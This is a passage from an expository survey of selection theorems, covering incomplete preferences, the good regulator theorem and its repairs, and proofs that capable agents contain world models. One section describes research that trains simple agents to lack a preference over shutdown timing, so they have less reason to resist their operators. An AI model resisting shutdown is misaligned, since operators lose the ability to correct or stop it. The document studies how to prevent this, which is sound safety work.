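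Risk makes it harder to say which choices are dominated, a problem that Francis and Gustafsson examine in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. One gamble gives A+ on heads and B on tails, and another gives B on heads and A on tails. The first seems better because it has the same chance of B, and A+ in place of A. However, whichever way the coin lands, the agent doesn't consider the second gamble's outcome worse than the first's. The second gamble is therefore dominated if "dominated" refers to the chances of each outcome, but not if it refers to a comparison in each state. The multi-utility theorems support the first reading, since every utility function in the set gives the first gamble a higher expected value. Selection over many independent tosses would also favour the first gamble if it rewarded A+ more than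 A.

### Mathematics, naming and application

Little of the disagreement is mathematical. Thornley doesn't dispute any of the cited theorems, and his critics haven't produced a theorem that derives completeness from avoiding dominated choices alone. The main open mathematical question is how far the argument about contracts extends when agents have different beliefs or learn as they trade.

Part of the dispute is about naming. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky wrote for, defines the term to include results that map consistent beliefs or decisions onto some mathematical structure. By that definition, the theorems of Savage and Cox are coherence theorems, and Thornley's title is false. In reply to critics, Thornley quoted several writers who had made the stronger claim that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or wastes resources.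 Yudkowsky also makes this claim in his essay, writing that failing to look like an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". Whatever the theorems are called, Thornley's objection to this claim is correct.

His distinction between theorems and money-pump arguments matters less. Any argument becomes a theorem if its assumptions are included in the statement, and Gustafsson's principle about what can still happen could be one of those assumptions. The substantive question would still be whether trained systems satisfy that principle.

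The most consequential part of the dispute is about application, because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer. If a system has no preference between being shut down early and running longer, it has less reason to resist its operators. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), which appeared in a machine-learning journal in 2025, tests a way to train agents to lack this preference. It counts an agent as preferring an option if the agent always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if the agent chooses at random. The researchers trained simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds. The reward for reaching a given episode length fell as an agent chose that length more often, so the best policy was to randomize between lengths and collect as many coins as possible within each one.

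The training process maximized a single number, but it was designed to produce incomplete preferences between individual episodes. A critic could restore a single utility function by defining it over a whole series of episodes, since the reward depends on earlier choices. That would be correct for the same reason as Shah's construction, but it would not help an operator predict whether the agent will resist shutdown in the next episode. The experiment also doesn't show that such preferences would survive in a much more capable system that trains on many tasks and can modify itself or make binding agreements, the case that most concerns Wentworth and Lorell.

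## Repairs of the good regulator theorem, 2021–2025

The coherence theorems are about an agent's preferences and don't establish what it has to store. Wentworth had addressed that question in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which repairs a result by Conant and Ashby. Their theorem assumes that the regulator sees the system's whole state, and under its definition even a constant action is a model. Wentworth extended the theorem to regulators with partial information, then found conditions under which a regulator has to keep a model in its memory.

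### From the state to the posterior

Wentworth begins by giving the regulator an input X, such as a sensor reading, in place of the state S. If X determines S, Conant and Ashby's proof still works.

When X leaves some doubt about S, Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the measure of success. After input x, the best action r is the one that maximizes

Σ P(s given x) · u(r, s),

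where u(r, s) is the utility of taking action r in state s. The input enters this sum only through the posterior, P(s given x), so two inputs with the same posterior have the same best actions. A regulator could still respond to them differently if several actions were equally good, but the variation would gain it nothing. Wentworth excludes it for the same reason that Conant and Ashby exclude needless randomness. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends only on the posterior.

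This version covers noisy sensors, but it is still a claim about behaviour. It says that the regulator acts as if it had calculated a posterior. A regulator that always takes the same action meets this condition whenever that action is best after every input.

### A memory for choices that come later

In Wentworth's main result, which readers call the Gooder Regulator theorem, the regulator receives information in two stages. It first receives X, keeps a summary M, and loses the rest. It then receives Y, which determines the decision problem it faces, and chooses an action using only M and Y. Y carries no evidence about S, but without it the regulator could choose an action as soon as it saw X and store only that action.

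The theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator's decisions maximize expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to keep something from the earlier part until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as it can without making any decision worse.
4. For any two inputs with different posteriors, some possible Y poses a problem in which the best actions differ.

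Under these conditions, M takes exactly one value for each posterior that X can produce. The proof has two directions.

Suppose inputs x and x′ lead to the same posterior. Then every action has the same expected utility after x as after x′, whatever Y turns out to be. A regulator that stored different values of M for x and x′ could merge the two values and decide just as well with less information, so condition 3 requires it to merge them.

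Now suppose the posteriors differ. By condition 4, there is some Y for which the best action after x is not the best action after x′. If M were the same in both cases, the regulator would act the same way for that Y, because it chooses its action using only M and Y. One of its decisions would then be suboptimal, which condition 1 rules out, so M must differ.

Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that the best strategy is unique. Without this assumption, condition 4 has to mean that no single action is best after both x and x′. If two actions are tied for best after x and only one of them is best after x′, the regulator can take that one in both cases and doesn't need to distinguish x from x′.

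The second direction never uses condition 3. An optimal regulator that stores unnecessary information must still separate different posteriors, and the penalty on storage only removes the unnecessary information. This matters for selection because an organism or a trained network may be under strong pressure to perform well but very little pressure to discard information.

### Three forecasts and a bet on rain

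Suppose an agent hears one of three equally common forecasts each morning. The chance of rain is 0.8 after forecast A or B, and 0.3 after C. At noon the agent chooses between a bet that pays $1 if it rains and a lottery ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.5. The bet is better after A or B and the ticket is better after C, so M must separate C from the other two but can merge A and B, as the smallest M does.

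| What M records | Bits stored | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| The exact forecast | 1.58 | $0.70 |
| Whether the forecast was C | 0.92 | $0.70 |
| Nothing | 0 | $0.63 |

If the ticket always has a 90% chance of winning, the agent should take it after every forecast, so the smallest M is constant even though the posteriors differ as much as before.

Condition 4 can require a lot of variety. Suppose the forecasts give the chance of rain in whole percentage points, from 0 to 100. If only the 50% ticket is on offer, one bit of memory is enough. Choices of this kind force the agent to distinguish all 101 forecasts only if it might be offered any of 100 different tickets, with winning chances of 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%.

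The theorem also requires exact optimality. An agent that treats forecasts of 80% and 81% as the same loses at most half a cent, and only when the ticket's price falls between them. The theorem puts performance strictly before storage, so it rules out merging the two forecasts to save storage. A process that traded performance against storage would usually allow it. Trained neural networks are rarely optimal, so the theorem doesn't directly support the conclusion of one commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that networks trained on very complex tasks will build and use internal models. That would require a version of the theorem for agents that make some mistakes.

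### Where the numbers are

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, disputes this wording. In the example, M could be a flag that the agent raises after A or B and lowers after C. The same flag would work if the chances of rain were 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, so nobody could recover the chances from the flag.

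The numbers affect how the agent uses the flag. When the flag is up, an agent that faces tickets of every kind must refuse those with a winning chance below 80% and accept those above. An observer could work out the posterior from enough of these choices. According to *Natural Abstraction*, the agent as a whole must therefore model the posterior, and part of the model may be built in before any forecast arrives. This is consistent with Wentworth's proof, which establishes only a one-to-one correspondence between values of M and posteriors.

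The correspondence also does not determine the format in which the agent stores M. Instead of a compact estimate of the chance of rain, the agent could store a lookup table of its answers to every possible offer. The table distinguishes the same forecasts, so it counts as the same M under the theorem, although its structure is very different.

### What statistics already contained

Each step of the theorem has a counterpart in older statistics.

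| Step in the theorem | Older result |
|---|---|
| Inputs with the same posterior can share a value of M | The posterior is a sufficient statistic for S |
| Inputs with different posteriors cannot | Anyone can calculate the posterior from any other sufficient statistic |
| The smallest M corresponds to the posterior | The posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic |
| Varied tasks require all of this information | Blackwell's theorem: only a sufficient summary serves every decision problem as well as the full data |

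The two directions of Wentworth's proof match the two halves of minimal sufficiency, which the online notes *Sufficient Statistics* call "sufficient" and "necessary". The usual likelihood-ratio test also groups the forecasts the same way. It puts A and B together because they are equally common before rain and equally common before dry weather. It keeps C separate because A is 2.7 times as common as C before rain but only 0.29 times as common before dry weather.

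QuantEcon's form of Blackwell's theorem is even closer because it compares sources of information by the posteriors they produce. The full forecast produces a posterior of 0.8 two-thirds of the time and 0.3 otherwise. The record of whether the forecast was C produces the same posteriors with the same frequencies, so it is just as useful for any decision about the weather.

Others have noticed parts of this. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats regulator theorems as corollaries of Wentworth's minimal map theorem and describes probability as a minimal sufficient statistic for outcomes. Under the minimal map theorem, the smallest summary of X that keeps everything relevant to S is the posterior. *Natural Abstraction* makes the connection to Blackwell and uses it to extend Wentworth's theorem, which identifies only the best memory. Each memory is itself a noisy source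 of information about S, so Blackwell's theorem can also rank some of the others, though it leaves many pairs unranked.

A memory that records only whether the forecast was A distinguishes A from B, which a record of only whether it was C does not. But the record of A is never more useful than the record of C for decisions about the weather. An agent that knows the forecast wasn't C can toss a coin and, on heads, act as if it was A. It then does so in 42% of cases before rain and 18% before dry weather, the same rates at which forecast A occurs.

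Wentworth weakens the older theorems' condition on the tasks. Blackwell's theorem covers every possible decision problem, whereas the Gooder Regulator theorem needs only one suitable problem for each pair of posteriors. Sometimes a single problem is enough for all pairs. For example, if the agent has to state the chance of rain and loses the square of its error, its best answer is the posterior itself. The change is small, but a selection argument needs it because no real environment contains every decision problem.

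Åström showed that a controller can discard everything except its belief state. Wentworth's theorem gives conditions under which the controller must keep all of that belief, which earlier control theory had not established in this form. The theorem covers one stored summary and one later decision rather than a continuing process.

When the memory is too small for optimal decisions, neither Wentworth's theorem nor minimal sufficiency determines what an agent should keep. An example in *Natural Abstraction* can be pictured as a game in which someone hides a coin in one of twelve boxes, arranged in three rows of four. The agent sees which box, and later receives $4 for naming the right row or $5 for naming the right column. If its memory M can take only three values, the agent should store the row, which guarantees $4, because storing columns would earn $3.75 on average. If M can take four values,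 it should store the column. The row and the column share no information, so an agent with slightly more memory keeps none of the information it would have kept with less. One therefore can't assume that an agent with limited memory has a blurred version of the full posterior.

### Low entropy with partial knowledge

Wentworth was not sure that his result about the posterior also held for Conant and Ashby's original aim, low entropy in the outcome Z. An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose its best action for each input separately, but entropy depends on all the outcomes together.

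In the exclusive-or example, Z is 0 if the regulator matches the coin. The regulator could observe the coin through the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, and copy the sensor when it reads 0.

| When the sensor reads 1, the regulator | Probability that Z is 0 | Entropy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Copies it half the time | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Does the opposite | 0.5 | 1 |

Doing the opposite makes Z as unpredictable overall as a fair coin, because Z is usually 0 after one reading and usually 1 after the other. The harm doesn't show if we consider each reading alone, because Z has an entropy of only 0.47 bits after either one.

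Alfred Harwood resolved Wentworth's doubt in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). Harwood's regulator sees only X, and even S and the action together may leave Z to chance. Suppose that after some input it takes action a with probability q and action b otherwise. With its behaviour after all other inputs fixed, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture,

P(Z) = q · Q_a(Z) + (1 − q) · Q_b(Z),

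where Q_a is the distribution that would result if it always took a after this input, and Q_b the one that would result if it always took b. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly greater if the parts differ. At least one of the two pure policies is therefore better than the mixture, unless a and b lead to the same distribution of outcomes. In that case the randomness is needless, and Harwood excludes it as Conant and Ashby did.

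The same argument applies to two inputs with the same posterior. If the regulator takes action a after one and action b after the other, it is in effect mixing a and b in a single situation, and it could do at least as well by always choosing one of them. The simplest regulator with minimum entropy therefore acts on the posterior alone, as in Wentworth's version for utility. The difficulty Wentworth suspected was not an obstacle. Harwood states that the result concerns behaviour, not internal structure, and that a regulator which always does the same thing may still satisfy it.

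### Whether the theorem covers a thermostat

Harwood had earlier written *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), an introduction to the original theorem. When a reader was surprised at how little the theorem states, Harwood agreed that it "has nothing to do with modelling and is not very interesting". A longer argument concerned Harwood's main example, a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature and heats the room accordingly.

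Richard Kennaway objected that the theorem leaves out every controller that senses the variable it controls, because the theorem's diagram has no loop from a controller's action back to what it senses. An ordinary thermostat is such a controller. It measures the temperature of the room, which in the theorem's terms is the outcome Z, not the state S, and its action affects what it measures next.

Harwood replied that one can unroll the loop into a sequence of time steps, in which each temperature influences the next heater setting. Another commenter added that heat takes minutes to reach the sensor, so short steps lose nothing. Kennaway answered that a thermostat operates in continuous time and that an endlessly repeating diagram is still a loop. Others suggested devices without feedback, such as a dishwasher, or a robot that estimates its position from how far its wheels have turned. Kennaway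 pointed out that if the wheels slip, the robot controls its estimated position, not its real one. A heating system without a thermometer would need to allow for the walls, the people in the room and their pets.

Kennaway is right about the diagram that Conant and Ashby used. Unrolling it is mathematically legitimate, but the theorem then implies very little about a thermostat, since a rule such as "heat below 20°C" already makes the action a function of the reading. The Gooder Regulator theorem doesn't easily fit a thermostat either, because later readings in a feedback loop carry evidence about the state and depend on earlier actions, while Wentworth's Y does neither.

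Kennaway also argued that precise control needs no model, citing a laboratory temperature controller that senses only the actual temperature. It uses PID control, which combines the current error, its running total and its rate of change. Kennaway's claim is true if a model must describe the room. But the running total is an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a model.

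In the discussion of the 2025 post, a commenter again asked for a practical system that the theorem describes. Harwood answered that "it's a toy model" and probably useless for most control engineering, but interesting because reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, even if it is never sufficient. For example, a thermostat that lets a room vary evenly between −25°C and 75°C achieves an average of 25°C, but a better one keeps the room in a narrow range around 25°C. The commenter replied that a bad thermostat could keep it in an equally narrow range around 40°C.

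### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues, who presented their theorem at the Artificial Life conference in October 2025, include feedback from the start. They describe the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that change state in discrete steps. The agent's internal state m determines its action. The action and the environment's current state w determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. The reading and m determine the agent's next state.

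An observer chooses a *good set*, which contains the pairs (m, w) that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists.

For example, a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 19°C or below, "hot" at 21°C or above, and "neither" at 20°C. The thermostat turns the heater on after "cold", turns it off after "hot", and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The good set contains every pair in which the room is between 19°C and 21°C.

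| Heater | Room | Next reading | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19°C | Neither | On, 20°C |
| On | 20°C | Hot | Off, 21°C |
| Off | 21°C | Neither | Off, 20°C |
| Off | 20°C | Cold | On, 19°C |

These four pairs form a regulating set. The observer can attribute to each state of the thermostat a belief consisting of the temperatures paired with that state in the regulating set. When the heater is on, the attributed belief is that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20°C or 21°C. These beliefs are possibilistic, meaning that they specify which temperatures are possible but assign no probabilities.

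To count as beliefs, they must change sensibly when a reading arrives. If the heater is on and the room is at 19°C or 20°C, the next temperature is 20°C or 21°C. The reading "neither" rules out 21°C. The heater stays on, so the thermostat's new belief is "19°C or 20°C", which includes the actual temperature. A perfect reasoner would know that the room is at exactly 20°C, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They require only that the new belief include every possibility that the old belief and the reading leave open.

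The general proof is short. A regulating set has three defining properties, and each is equivalent to a property of the attributed beliefs:

- The machines never leave the set exactly when the beliefs always change consistently.
- The set is non-empty exactly when at least one of the agent's states has a belief that some state of the environment satisfies.
- The set lies inside the good set exactly when, in every state, the agent believes that its goal is met.

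An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment and as always acting in ways that, according to those beliefs, will let it continue to succeed. This holds for every good regulator, including thermostats that sense what they control and organisms that regulate only their own body temperature. In the organism's case, the good set concerns its own states, but the attributed beliefs still concern its surroundings.

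Because the result is this general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its single belief never changes, and is roughly "the world is in one of the states in which I go on working". Virgo and colleagues do not recommend taking this interpretation seriously, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin with a model. They also stress how much depends on the observer, who chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the regulating set. A larger regulating set gives vaguer beliefs. If the same thermostat also works in a different room, the observer can equally well interpret it as having a model of that room.

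The theorem does not yet cover random systems, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it. For example, a regulator that leaves the good set once in a million steps has no regulating set around its usual behaviour.

### Stored and attributed models

Erasing the flag distinguishes Wentworth's kind of model from theirs. If someone erases it before noon, the agent with the three forecasts can no longer tell C from A and B, and its average winnings fall from $0.70 to $0.63. A process that rewards winnings therefore favors agents that preserve the flag. Once the tasks are fixed, the theorem identifies, without relying on an observer's choice of interpretation, information that the agent needs.

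Attributed beliefs don't have to play any such role. Suppose a timer replaces the thermostat. It has no sensor and turns the heater on and off at alternate steps. If the room is at 20°C when the heater comes on, the temperature will alternate between 20°C and 21°C forever. The timer is a good regulator by the definition, and its attributed beliefs are more precise than the thermostat's. When the heater is on, the belief attributed to the timer is that the room is certainly at 20°C, and when the heater is off, that it is certainly at 21°C.

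If the room starts at 25°C, the thermostat brings it down into the good range, while the timer keeps it at 25°C or 26°C. Selection across rooms with different starting temperatures would therefore favour the thermostat, even though an observer can attribute more exact knowledge to the timer.

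## Proofs that capable agents contain world models, 2024–2026

Machine-learning researchers have proved results about what agents must know to perform well under varied conditions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt began this line of work in 2024 with a theorem about changes in the environment. As Richens and colleagues summarize it in a later paper, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which predicts what will happen when somebody interferes with part of the environment.

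Suppose an agent runs a boiler and sees a thermometer and a pressure gauge, whose readings rise and fall together. If it knows how probable each pair of readings is after each action, it can plan for any goal about the readings. But those probabilities don't show whether the temperature affects the pressure or the reverse. If an engineer installs a valve that holds the pressure constant, the agent must know which affects the other to predict the temperature. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

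These theorems assume a limit on the agent's regret, which is how far its performance falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. If the agent succeeds with probability V and the best possible agent with probability V*, its regret is

δ = 1 − V/V*.

An agent that succeeds 72% of the time when 80% is possible has a regret of 0.1. According to Nayebi, the 2024 theorem applies to deterministic agents whose maximum regret is within a set limit, so a single bad failure is enough to exclude an agent.

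### Choices that reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues (now including David Abel and Alexis Bellot) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their theorem, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, applies to an environment with finitely many states. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

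The agent receives a goal and acts on it. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of parts. An either-or goal lets the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer, and has to judge which is more likely to work. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret, called its failure rate in the paper, is at most δ for every goal up to depth n. Unlike Savage's theorem, it doesn't require the agent's preferences to satisfy any axioms.

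The proof uses either-or goals to probe probabilities. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot has to push it ten times. If the robot's first move is to turn left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot has unlimited time to return to the door between pushes, so only its first turn affects its chance of success.

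| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot turns right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more. An observer who sees only these first turns can estimate the door's probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes the robot would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695.

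A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely side as long as that side is at least half as likely as the other. It might already turn left at 6, or still turn right at 7, but it has to turn right at 5 and left at 8, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.55 and 0.75.

Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment. If P̂ is the estimate of P, its error satisfies

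|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101, because each attempt has two parts and the first turn adds one. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most about 0.075. With δ = 0.9, it could be as large as 0.22, but goals of depth 1,001 would reduce this maximum to 0.071. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the possible success rate must therefore contain accurate information if it maintains that rate on very long goals.

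The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, goals of depth 101 with δ = 0.1 allow an error of nearly 0.005, or almost five times the probability, and the robot may treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to help verify that plans are safe, but such a model could omit the rare accidents that matter most.

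*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals can also reveal the probabilities. Suppose another door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot can choose between two goals, seeing it open on one push or seeing it stay shut on four pushes in a row. The robot should choose the single opening, because 0.3 is more than 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. With three pushes instead of four, it should choose the door staying shut, because 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 is more than 0.3. These two choices place the door's probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318. The error from goals of this kind shrinks roughly as log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound.

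### An experiment with small random environments

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state, so the average probability of a possible outcome was at least 0.2. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random moves, and queried each agent with either-or goals of different depths. The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities.

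| Moves in training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound didn't apply to any of them. The extraction still worked fairly well, and the average error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. Longer goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, whose choices reflected poor estimates of the environment.

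The experiment shows that the method still works on agents that violate its assumptions. It can't show that agents develop models without being designed to, because each of these agents was built to estimate the transition probabilities from its training moves and plan with the estimates. The extraction procedure had no access to those estimates.

### Immediate goals and single rewards

Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a model in this sense. A robot whose goal is to be outside at the next step only has to identify which door is more likely to open. Choosing the left door is optimal if the left and right doors open with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, but also if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even the choices of an agent that is optimal for every next-step goal put no limit on any single transition probability. In an environment where all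 actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the choices can't rule out such an environment, so any value of a single transition probability remains possible.

The choices still reveal comparisons, for example that the left door is at least as good as the right one. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much information an optimal policy carries. They accept the 2025 theorem's assumption about goals as valid but find that class of goals unnatural, and note that the goals have to be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They instead consider an agent that maximizes a single reward and always takes the same action in the same state.

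With n states and m actions there are mⁿ policies of this kind. Before seeing the policy, the observer treats all possible environments as equally likely. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Ties are so rare that they have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which is

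n · log₂ m bits

of mutual information. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

The result is the same for every reward that varies across states. It holds even for an agent that cares only about the next step, if the agent might start anywhere. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, because the 46 bits consist of comparisons between actions rather than estimates of any one probability.

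The figure is also the number of bits needed to write down the policy. It depends on what the observer knows beforehand, and is smaller if the observer already has some idea what the actions do. Someone who knows that "left" usually moves a robot left will learn less from seeing the robot turn left towards its charger. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model.

### Average regret and agents that randomize

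Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent. A robot that chooses its first turn by tossing a coin always has a 50% chance of winning, so its regret is never more than 0.5, and an observer can't learn anything about the door from its choices. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomize and whose failure rate is below 0.5, which excludes the coin-tossing robot.

Nayebi's 2026 theorems also drop the worst-case limit, which the experiment had shown to be unrealistic, and assume only that regret is low on average. The starting point is a lemma about a bet with two sides, of which exactly one wins. Let w be the probability that the agent picks the less likely side, and m the distance of either side's chance from ½. Then

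δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the better side wins 75% of the time, m is 0.25 and regret is two-thirds of w. An agent with a regret of 0.01 on this bet therefore picks the wrong side at most 1.5% of the time. If the bet is close to even, m is near zero and low regret hardly restricts which side the agent picks.

Each either-or goal about the door is a bet of this kind. The nearly even bets are those with k close to the median, and the agent may answer them badly. On the rest, low regret forces mostly correct answers. Nayebi chooses a margin γ to separate the two groups and proves that the average error in the extracted probabilities is at most

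√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + δ̄ · (1 + 2γ)/(4γ),

apart from terms of order 1/n. Here δ̄ is the average regret, and n counts attempts rather than depth. With γ = 0.25, δ̄ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0173 + 0.0150, or about 0.032. More attempts shrink only the 0.0173, which comes from the nearly even bets. The margin is free to vary, but choosing 0.1 or 0.4 would weaken the bound to about 0.04.

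Averaging makes the assumption easier to meet, and sometimes makes it too easy. The averages run over every combination of state, action and next state, and in a large environment most combinations are rare or impossible. With 100 states, the mean transition probability is 0.01. An agent that always bets on "at most k" is wrong only when k is below the median, which happens for about 1% of the questions, so its average regret is about 0.01. A model extracted from this agent has a probability of zero for every transition, but its average error is also 0.01, well within the bound.

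In an environment of this size, then, an agent can achieve an average regret of 0.01 without any knowledge. The theorem is informative only when average regret is well below one divided by the number of states. The agent that always bets the same way resembles the constant regulator that counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition. In the part of the paper about hidden states, Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring that each side be clearly the better bet in a fair share of the tests.

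Nayebi also shows that if the agent's actions count as interventions, the extracted model predicts their effects but doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose a lamp lights half the time whether or not the agent presses a button. In one machine, a hidden coin flip controls the lamp and the button does nothing. In another, pressing the button reverses the coin's effect. If the agent didn't press the button and the lamp lit, pressing it would have made no difference in the first machine but would have kept the lamp dark in the second. Both machines have the same transition probabilities, so even an agent that is perfect at all the either-or goals need not know which one it faces.

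### Bets about what the agent cannot see

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state. Cifuentes's version of the theorem covers this case, with goals that still refer to the true states. A blindfolded robot can do as well as any other at the ten-push goal by choosing its first turn correctly and then moving at random, because it will eventually push the door ten times. The robot may never learn that it succeeded, but it must know how often the door opens to choose its first turn well.

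As Cifuentes notes, this argument relies on unlimited time, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The argument also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to hidden states. An agent for which every state looks the same can then be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden world. Goals about hidden states can be reasonable in a selection argument, because selection can depend on outcomes the agent never observes. Natural selection, for example, favours animals whose offspring survive, even if the parents die before the offspring hatch.

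Nayebi instead uses goals about observations. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observations that might follow. The agent bets on whether the result will be in the set, and then the environment carries out the actions. Since the agent never chooses the actions, the competence Nayebi assumes is skill at forecasting. This assumption is close to the conclusion, but a proof must still show which forecasts an agent's memory has to support.

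An agent's predictive state is the list of correct probabilities for all such tests, given what it has observed so far. The belief state Åström described is one way to hold the same information. Bets at even odds aren't enough for an observer to recover the predictive state. Suppose somebody has tossed a biased coin and covered it, and the agent will later see the result. Heads is the better bet whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities, but in which the best answer to each possible even bet is the same. An observer could never tell which of the two a perfect agent was in by watching it bet.

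The solution is the one that separated the weather forecasts in the Gooder Regulator example, which is to offer lottery tickets with different chances of winning. An agent that prefers a bet on heads to a ticket with a 75% chance reveals that heads is more likely than 0.75. If an observer offers K tickets with evenly spaced chances, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

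2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten tickets and a perfect agent, this means a typical error of at most 0.05. The limit rises to about 0.07 with an average regret of 0.001, and to 0.15 with an average regret of 0.01. With a single ticket, the limit is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, which is no better than always guessing ½.

The observer also recovers only the predictions it asks about, one test at a time. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the rule that updates these predictions after each action and observation, if the rule is linear and a finite set of tests is enough to summarize the past.

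### What memory has to keep

Bets at even odds can still show what an agent must remember. Suppose a robot passes a light that is either red or green, then enters a corridor that looks the same in both cases. The door at the end opens with probability 0.75 after a red light and 0.25 after a green one. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet on whether the door will open with the same probabilities in each, and its regret averages 1/3 over the two cases whatever those probabilities are.

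Nayebi's memory theorem generalizes this. Consider pairs of histories that end in the same observation, together with tests on which the best bets are opposite and both have a margin of at least γ. If q is the share of all pairs and tests for which this is true and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the histories, then

average regret ≥ q · 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.25, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 on these pairs can confuse such histories in at most 3% of cases. The Gooder Regulator theorem's similar conclusion holds only for agents that never make a suboptimal choice, so this result is more useful for applying selection theorems to trained networks.

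The theorem requires memory only for distinctions that the tests reward. If nobody asks the robot about the door, it can forget the light. It can also forget the light if the door's probabilities of opening are 0.9 and 0.6 and all bets are at even odds, since it should bet on opening in both cases. Nayebi states more generally that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. The knowledge a trained system needs therefore depends on its training tasks, and a system that does well on a narrow set of tasks may have large gaps in what it knows.

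Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, make use of such gaps. They prove that an agent that can carry out general instructions, such as picking up a red block, must have a *partial* world model, which predicts the results of only some actions in some situations. A robot arm next to a block needs to predict what happens when it grips, but an arm across the room gains little from that prediction. In tabletop robotics tasks, using language models as partial models left the planner with fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than full models did. But when a simulated arm had to stack three blocks with a limited search budget, mistakes about which actions were possible caused severe failures, even with a perfect simulator.

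The memory theorem allows an agent to remember more than it needs. A robot that records everything it has ever seen never confuses two histories, so it satisfies the theorem without any organized knowledge. The same recording would satisfy a result that Nayebi calls informational modularity. Under that result, if the tests fall into several groups, memory must keep the distinctions that each group rewards, but it need not be divided into separate modules.

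Nayebi also proves that memory has to track background conditions that reverse the best bet, and compares these to the emotional and bodily states that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. The proof establishes only that memory holds this information, not that the information influences the agent in the way hunger or fear does. Another result is that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and neither stores unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match, up to a relabelling of their contents. As with the Gooder Regulator theorem, real agents are under little pressure to avoid storing unnecessary distinctions.

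### From extracting a model to using one

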